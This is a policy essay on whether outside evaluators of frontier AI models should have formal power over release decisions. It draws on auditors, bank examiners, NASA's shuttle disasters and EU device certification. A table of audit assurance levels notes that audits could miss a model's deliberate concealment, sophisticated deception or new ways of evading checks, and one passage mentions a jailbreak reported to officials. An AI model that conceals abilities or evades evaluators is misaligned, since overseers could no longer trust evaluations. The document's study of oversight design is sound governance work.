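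The case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. According to the court's 2017 judgment, TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times over ten years and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. The records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

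The court held that the rules at the time did not generally require a notified body to do any of those things. The body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could refuse a certificate but had little duty to look for reasons to refuse one, and a more suspicious certifier might have lost customers to its competitors.

Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, notified bodies must carry out an unannounced inspection at least once every five years and test samples of some devices. There were too few qualified notified bodies to recertify everything under the stricter rules in time, so in 2023 legislators extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

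### What an auditor's opinion can do

A company whose shares trade in the United States must have an independent accountant audit its yearly accounts. The company prepares the accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. An adverse opinion, meaning that the accounts as a whole are misleading, doesn't stop the company from making or selling anything. But the Securities and Exchange Commission treats accounts with such an opinion as failing to meet its filing requirements, so the company would be late with its annual report. It would also find it harder to raise money and could eventually lose its exchange listing.

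To avoid these consequences, large companies correct their figures before the auditor issues an opinion, so they almost never receive an adverse one. The auditor's influence therefore comes mostly from private arguments before publication, as an AI evaluator's often does. But the auditor has a much stronger position, because both sides know what the SEC will do if they can't agree.

Securities law also deals with two problems that AI evaluators have.

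1. An auditor may discover something serious and get no response. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a significant illegal act that management won't correct must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must go to the SEC directly, even if it also resigns.
2. An auditor may leave after a dispute. The company must disclose the change within four business days and describe any significant disagreement from the previous two years or so. The departing auditor writes a public letter saying whether that description is right. An AI evaluator that resigns may be bound to silence by its contract.

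An auditor's power to reject a company's accounts doesn't help if the auditor doesn't use it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in December 2001. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and a serious dispute would have put that yearly income at risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and dismissing the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

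### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic has compared the METR staff who work inside the company to resident bank examiners. Regulators station these examiners at the largest American banks for long periods. The examiners can inspect any of a bank's records and question its staff, and the bank can't choose them or send them away.

Bank examiners' daily work may resemble METR's, but examiners work for an agency with powers of its own. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818, a bank's federal regulator can order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove its executives. Examiners recommend these actions, and more senior officials decide. If a bank's capital falls to a critical level, the law generally requires the regulator to close it or put it under government control within 90 days. An examiner can therefore warn a bank that an order may follow, whereas METR can warn Anthropic that a critical report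 may follow.

Bank examiners also work largely in secret, and their ratings are confidential partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. This secrecy is tolerable when the regulator can act on what the examiners find. AI evaluators who have no regulator to act on their findings depend much more on being able to publish them.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure on 10 March 2023 shows that supervisors may not use the powers they have. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that its supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the problems they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had the access and legal authority they needed, but they kept gathering evidence and giving the bank more time. They had started preparing an informal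 enforcement agreement in 2022 but hadn't finished it when the bank failed.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

Of the bodies discussed here, NASA is the most like an AI developer, because it owned the space shuttle, wrote the rules for flying it, and decided when to launch. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They worried that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

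Transcripts in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident show that NASA officials asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger on a conference call the night before the launch, and he couldn't. A lot of soot had got past a seal on the coldest flight, but some had also got past one on a launch at 75°F. One NASA manager, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation against launching. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, objected to what he saw as a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful missions under the existing rules.

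Mulloy's objection had some merit, since a 53°F limit might have delayed the launch for months. But the 24 earlier successes did not rule out a substantial risk. Even if the true chance of a disaster had been 12% per flight, 24 flights in a row would have been safe about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). And none of those flights had taken place in such cold weather. The record therefore could not establish whether the launch was safe or dangerous.

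The outcome therefore depended on who had to prove their case. NASA normally made contractors show that they were ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that the engineers that night instead had to "prove that we should not launch". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, first presented the recommendation to wait, but changed his mind after a colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He later explained, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

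A veto gives little protection if the people who hold it depend on whoever wants to go ahead. Thiokol had something close to a veto, because Hardy had also said he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers withdrew that advice themselves after a private discussion of about half an hour, without polling their engineers. The commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer".

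Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, testified that they had not known about the objection. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

### What NASA changed after Columbia

In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been left to prove that the situation was unsafe, as engineers had been in the Challenger case 17 years earlier.

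The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up an independent engineering and safety centre that year. It later appointed "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and crew health, who work outside the programmes they check. Programme managers need a technical authority's formal agreement before accepting significant safety risks. If the authority refuses, the dispute goes to more senior people on both sides, and finally to the head of NASA.

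The new system was tested before the launch of the shuttle Discovery in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both formally recommended against flying, because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two objectors did not press their case further, partly because the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as 24 safe flights didn't prove much in 1986. This time, however, the decision-maker knew about the objections and took public responsibility for overriding them.

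### Where does the comparison with AI fail?

The older industries have more settled tests. Auditors work from published accounting standards. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect catastrophic system failures to be extremely improbable, which usually means about one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies have no comparable shared measure of whether a model can replace a weapons expert, and models keep scoring near the maximum on the substitute tests they use. An evaluator with the power to block a release would have to rely much more on judgment than an aircraft inspector does, and would find it harder to defend a refusal.

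This is a reason for caution about vetoes, but agreed standards don't always have to come first. In 1933, Congress began requiring independent audits for companies that sold securities to the public. The American accounting profession started issuing regular guidance on accounting principles only in 1939, and the audit requirement gave it a strong reason to do so.

AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing fixed it, and the aircraft was still valuable afterward. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 110 days, as METR estimates, they would grow almost fiftyfold in the same period. A model held back for that long would lose nearly all of its commercial value, so its developer would fight much harder against a long review. The test evidence would also go out of date sooner, because a developer may change a model's training,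 tools and safeguards within weeks, while a certificate for an aircraft design can remain useful for decades.

The shortage of qualified evaluators may be the hardest difference to remove quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration had too few engineers to oversee Boeing, and Europe ran short of notified bodies, even though both fields had been training specialists for decades. Much of the expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies, and METR's staff is small. If the law required an evaluator's consent now, companies would either face long waits or turn to less capable evaluators who were willing to approve quickly.

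These differences matter less for rules about procedure. Even without an agreed test of dangerous capabilities, rules can require a decision-maker to wait for a report, send the same text to the board, or let a departing evaluator explain why it left. The table compares who has authority in each field, with frontier AI in the last row.

| Field | Who tests | Who decides | Effect of a bad finding | How it has failed |
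|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons | Armed services, under an independent director | Senior Pentagon officials | None binding, but full production must wait for the report | Almost a thousand F-35s delivered before the decision |
| US medicines | The maker | FDA | The FDA can refuse approval; advisers' votes don't bind it | Aducanumab approved without a single adviser's support |
| US aircraft | The maker, partly on the FAA's behalf | FAA, or staff it delegates to | No certificate, so airlines can't fly the aircraft | Boeing staff didn't pass on a worrying MCAS test |
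| EU medical devices | The maker, with checks by a notified body | The notified body | No certificate, so no legal sale | Announced visits missed PIP's fraud |
| US company accounts | An independent auditor | The company, under SEC rules | The SEC won't accept the accounts | Andersen approved Enron's accounts |
| US banks | Government examiners | The regulator | Possible orders, fines or removal of executives | Supervisors acted too slowly on Silicon Valley Bank |
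| NASA, since Columbia | Programme engineers, with independent technical authorities | Programme managers; the head of NASA in a dispute | The dispute goes to more senior officials | No comparable loss of a crew; before the change, Challenger and Columbia |
| Frontier AI | Mostly the developer, with some external evaluators | The developer | None binding | No outside evaluator's finding is publicly known to have stopped a release |

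## Should evaluators have formal standing, and in what form?

Formal standing means a rule or contract gives an evaluator's finding a defined effect on the developer's decision. That effect could be as small as requiring the developer to reply in writing or as large as a veto. There are good arguments against a veto, but most are much weaker against more limited forms of standing.

### Should the decision stay with the developer?

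OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would leave release decisions to developers. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a launch. OpenAI warns that building a new institution is hard, and it prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper".

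The developer also knows its model best. Its staff trained the model and use it every day, while an outsider may get a week to test it. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) argues for binding regulation but accepts that developers are better placed than regulators to evaluate their own models.

Much of that advantage exists because developers choose what to share. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR largely agreed with the company about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. A well-informed developer can also have a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position has a lot to lose if it finds its next model too dangerous to release.

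Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, because people harmed by a model can sue the company that made it. An evaluator that wrongly blocks a useful model loses much less, so it may be too cautious. But liability works poorly for the dangers that risk thresholds cover. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and nobody can sue until the harm has happened. Insurance may not cover the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers have begun moving to exclude AI-related harms.

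The science of evaluation is also immature. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, so an evaluator who blocked a release might be wrong. But the developer has to rely on the same weak tests, so there is reason to choose the standard of proof carefully, whoever applies it.

The objection that evaluators are few and accountable to nobody is harder to answer. METR lists only 25 technical staff, and no regulator licenses them. A company's executives at least answer to directors and shareholders, though they mostly share the company's interest in releasing the model. A government could make evaluators accountable through licences, inspections and appeals, but that would take years.

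False alarms also do harm, because they keep useful models from the people who need them. Suppose that 5 of every 100 planned releases are dangerous, and that an evaluator objects to 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it would object to 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its objections would be false alarms.

Acting on all of the objections could still be worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, needless safeguards cost $50 million and a missed crossing costs $950 million. The false alarms would cost $475 million, and the correct objections would save about $4.3 billion. But if every objection came in the last week before launch, when acting needlessly costs $450 million, the false alarms would cost as much as the correct objections saved. False alarms are therefore a strong argument against late objections, but a weaker one against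 outside authority in general.

Competition is one of the main reasons not to leave the decision with the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". A developer can also rewrite its thresholds. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Its board approved them, and no outsider had to. Ayobami adds that when each company writes its own thresholds, one may pause over a model while another releases a very similar one.

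The shortage of accountable evaluators is a good reason not to give them a veto yet, but it doesn't justify letting a company leave their findings unanswered.

### A written answer and a hearing with the board

OpenAI's plan includes the weakest form of standing. A developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, but could then release the model whatever the findings were.

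The plan depends on CAISI having enough people to do the work. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A government could therefore remove the check by underfunding the agency. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that CAISI's budget is $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year.

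The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, calling OpenAI's list of obligations "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". OpenAI does say the mandatory evaluations should start only once CAISI is ready, but it sets no date.

A company could also meet the duty with an empty reply. Anthropic answered METR's caveats about Mythos 5 in one sentence, which would probably satisfy a rule that only required a response. A better rule would require the company to say whether it accepts each finding, give its evidence, and explain what result would change its mind. Brundage and colleagues want the audit record to include the company's objections and how the auditors dealt with them. Unresolved disputes could go to arbitration, as long as this didn't delay the audit.

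They also want the board to receive the full, unredacted report. Anthropic already has a similar channel for its staff. If an employee reports that the Responsible Scaling Officer has broken the policy, at least one director must receive the report. The company could give external reviewers the same right without changing who makes the release decision.

Directors need time to read the report before launch, the power to stop the release, and technical advice from someone other than the managers who want to go ahead. Even then they may side with the company. Requiring them to hear the evaluator and record a decision would at least ensure that they know of the evaluator's objections. Before the Challenger launch, senior officials never learned of the engineers' objection.

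### A waiting period

A stronger rule would postpone a release for a fixed time after an evaluator reported that the model had plausibly crossed a threshold. OpenAI's plan is weaker because the release waits for CAISI's evaluation but not for anyone to resolve a bad result. Anthropic may eventually require external review to finish before its board considers a risk report. An adverse finding would not automatically delay a release under either company's document.

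During the wait, the company could run more tests or add safeguards, and the evaluator could confirm or withdraw its objection. The company could then release the model even if the two still disagreed. In the invented example, a last-minute postponement adds $400 million to the cost of acting needlessly. A company that knew the rule in advance could leave room for a delay in its schedule and avoid much of that cost.

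The rule would need to define an adverse finding precisely, and the evaluator would need access to the model early enough to make one. Even then, an overcautious evaluator might trigger the rule for every model, unless a second evaluator had to agree. A stubborn company might do nothing until the delay ended. And if staff could keep using the model during the delay, the rule would do little to prevent theft or sabotage inside the company.

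### Who should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Anthropic has recommended that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate, which would give outsiders more authority than a waiting period would. Countries that wrote this into law would try to use the same standards of evidence. In the meantime, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary agreements.

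Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks less careful competitors would then set the pace and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommendations are supposed to describe what would keep the world safe, so by Anthropic's own account anything less is presumably not enough.

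Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a long pause, which could make it lose its place among the leading developers. But it isn't a reason for the company to decide for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Crossing the automated research threshold mainly means more security work and reporting, and the policy requires a delay only while no competitor is close behind. Anthropic could therefore let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed that threshold, and keep the release decision, without losing much ground to competitors.

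Ayobami would have regulators write a single set of thresholds that applies to every company. Each risk level would have a list of tasks, and a model that could do any one of them, or something equally difficult, would belong to that level. The level would determine which safeguards the developer had to add, or whether it had to stop.

This would make it harder for a company to argue that its model hadn't crossed a threshold, but the tasks on each list would need to be about equally hard. In Ayobami's illustrative list for autonomy, the third level includes doing the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic and proposing changes to machine learning models that beat the baselines on public benchmarks. The second task is much easier, so it would probably determine when the safeguards began. Regulators would also have to update the lists as quickly as AI improves.

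A joint determination would need fewer new institutions and procedures. The company and the evaluator would each give a verdict, and if they disagreed, a third expert would decide. Either party's verdict might be enough to require a filter on questions about pathogens, while a long halt to development might need agreement from two of the three. The main danger is that the rules would not specify the standard of proof.

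### Certification before release

Another group of proposals would have private bodies certify models. The government would set the outcomes a safe system must achieve, then license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether systems achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted this model for two years. Its paper *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* insists that IVOs must test the models themselves instead of just checking a company's paperwork.

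California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to give evaluators formal standing in law. As introduced, the bill would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists easier access to insurance and an advantage over competitors as further incentives.

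A voluntary certificate can't stop a company that is willing to launch without one. Fathom now thinks certification should be compulsory where the danger is catastrophic. Governments could also pressure developers by refusing to buy uncertified models, although this would have little effect on a company that doesn't sell to governments.

Brundage and colleagues warn that giving a company broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. The company would have less reason to be careful, and the audit wouldn't make up for that.

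A certificate's value depends on how closely the verifier looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. The last column gives their January 2026 view of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Already |
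| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic resembled the second level in length and in the use of staff interviews, but METR didn't test the unreleased models.

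An audit costs little next to the $50 million for safeguards in the invented example. The harder problem is how little an audit at the lower levels can establish. A typical AAL-1 audit would conclude that three weeks of testing "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion would satisfy an evidence-of-crossing standard but fall well short of ruling the danger out. A certificate at this level could give the public more confidence than the audit justified.

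Certificates also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose tying each one to a particular model version, set of safeguards and form of deployment, and downgrading it automatically after a material change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would use IVOs differently. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

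### A public authority with the power to block

Sexton wants every frontier model to pass a review before release and suggests that CAISI could conduct it. A model that failed could not go on sale. Blocking decisions would be temporary and reversible where possible, and people who defend critical infrastructure would get access first. Unlike a private verifier, CAISI could easily consult the intelligence agencies about classified threats.

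Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supports giving the government power to block models, following the example of the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei previously favoured transparency rules because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, but now believes the risks are clear enough to justify binding rules. The government could act against a model after an outside assessment, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate those dangers.

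Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) sets out how an evaluator's finding could trigger that power. An agency could act if an independent evaluation found that a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards. It could also act if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

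One of several optional limits Anthropic suggests would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could act only after an adverse finding from the evaluator or the developer, or a failure in the evaluation process. This would give evaluators much more standing than they have under any current American law, and it would protect companies from officials who disliked them for other reasons. But if every evaluator missed a danger that the agency could see, the agency might be unable to act.

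The agency might also have to wait until the first dangerous model was already on the market, because the framework refers to the risk from models "as deployed". Anthropic's draft bill in October was narrower still, because it would have required the government to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The June framework mentions imminence only as a reason for faster or temporary court action.

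A public authority can be slow, and the White House can interfere with its decisions. According to Sexton, the June export controls on Claude Fable 5 came about after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. If a competitor's complaint can get a model taken off the market, fixed criteria and published reasons would be a clear improvement, even for developers.

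### A veto for the evaluator

The strongest form of standing would forbid a release unless an independent evaluator agreed to it. Sexton's alternative to CAISI review comes closest, because licensed private verifiers would in effect control model release. Sexton sees a weakness in the current bills because IVOs could only report to the Commerce Secretary.

A private veto would protect the decision from politicians, but an organisation with a few dozen staff would control products worth billions of dollars. It would need a licence, published criteria and a quick route of appeal. It would also need some legal protection, since a company could sue over a refusal. Brundage and colleagues worry that the threat of lawsuits could make auditors decline to audit the riskiest systems, which most need checking. They support narrow protection for auditors who follow good practice.

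An evaluator might also be too timid to use its veto. Blocking a model would invite a lawsuit and a public fight, whereas approving one would usually have no immediate consequence.

A veto could also make developers share less with evaluators. Suppose a company thinks inviting an evaluator is worth $20 million in public trust and useful advice, and sees a 10% chance of a serious objection. If the evaluator can only publish a critical report, which would cost the company $24 million, the expected cost is $2.4 million, so the company invites it. If the evaluator can block a launch, which would cost the company $450 million, the expected cost is $45 million, so the company doesn't invite it.

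The obvious remedy is to require developers to give evaluators access. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors assume the worst when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. Anthropic's framework would have a similar effect by making it a violation to give an evaluator too little access.

These rules can force a company to hand over documents but can't make its employees speak freely. METR learned a great deal from interviews and internal drafts, and staff might be much more guarded with someone who could block their product. One solution is to have an embedded evaluator investigate and advise, and a separate certifier or agency decide. The outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators separately from testing and auditing, which would fit this arrangement. Employees would still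 have some reason for caution, because the embedded team would have to report serious dangers.

### Evaluator shopping and capture

Giving evaluators more power also gives companies more reason to look for a lenient one. Suppose each of five licensed evaluators has an independent 60% chance of objecting to a model. A company that had to accept the first evaluator's judgment would face an objection 60% of the time, but a company that could keep trying until one approved would fail only if all five objected, which would happen about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Real evaluators' judgments would be correlated, so the effect would be smaller.

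Anthropic's framework suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign the best to developers in high-stakes cases. This would work well with a dozen good evaluators, but there would be few to choose from if only two or three specialised in biological weapons.

An evaluator can lose its independence because it wants more work, even if developers don't shop around for one. Sexton fears that verifiers paid by the companies would become rubber stamps. In other fields, auditors often have to limit any one client to 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues note that this limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few clients. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

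Their main protection is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the public board that inspects American accounting firms. It would set standards, repeat some audits to check them, and revoke the credentials of firms that did badly. Many of its directors would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint or remove members so that none controlled it alone.

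Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organisations could gain work and influence from the plan. The staff have disclosed those ties, and the rules they propose would also restrict their own organisations. Still, people outside the field should have a large part in writing the final version.

### Ten days before launch

A hypothetical case shows how three of these designs would handle a dispute. Ten days before launch, an evaluator reports a 40% chance that a model has crossed a biological risk threshold. The developer thinks the chance is 10% and wants to launch without further safeguards. The deadlines in the table are also hypothetical.

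| | Written answer and board hearing | Waiting period and outside panel | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days before launch | The evaluator sends its finding to the chief executive and the directors | The evaluator files its finding, which starts a wait of 20 working days | The evaluator sends its finding to the authority, which is already reviewing the model |
| Next deadline | 3 days before launch: the company has answered in writing, and the directors have heard both sides | 3 days before launch: both sides have given the panel their evidence | 8 days before launch: the authority decides whether to order a hold of up to 30 days |
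| Planned launch day | The company launches unless the directors object, and publishes the finding and its answer | No launch | No launch if there is a hold |
| Final deadline | None | 11 days after: the panel rules on the threshold. 18 days after: the wait ends | 22 days after: the authority approves the model, sets conditions or refuses |
| Who decides on release | The company | The company, after adding any safeguards the ruling requires | The authority, subject to appeal |
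| If nobody acts in time | Launch | Launch after the wait | The law must say |

If the evaluator got a hearing before the board, the model would probably still launch on time. Postponing needlessly at this late stage would cost $450 million. If the directors counted only $95 million, a tenth of the public harm from a missed threshold crossing, they would postpone only if they thought the chance of a crossing was above 83% (450/545), so they could believe everything the evaluator told them and still launch.

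Suppose the outside panel estimated a 25% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. The panel would find that the model had crossed it under a cannot-rule-out standard, but that it hadn't under a best-estimate standard. The rules would have to specify which standard applies before the dispute began.

The public authority would count the full $950 million of harm. On the day it received the finding, a 25% chance would be too low to justify a delay, since the break-even point would be 32%. But if it ordered a hold while it investigated, most of the cost of postponement would already have been incurred by the time it ruled. Safeguards would then cost closer to $50 million, and a 25% chance would easily justify them. A hold can therefore change the right decision even without new information, which is a good reason to require evidence before ordering one.

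OpenAI's plan would work much like the arrangement in the first column, with CAISI in place of the evaluator and no guaranteed hearing with the directors. Anthropic's June framework might not affect this launch, because it calls for evaluators to review a company's latest risk report but doesn't require their approval for each release.

If the evaluator had reported early enough for safeguards to cost only $50 million, the break-even point would have been 5%. The developer's own estimate of 10% would then have justified adding the safeguards, provided the developer counted the full harm to the public.
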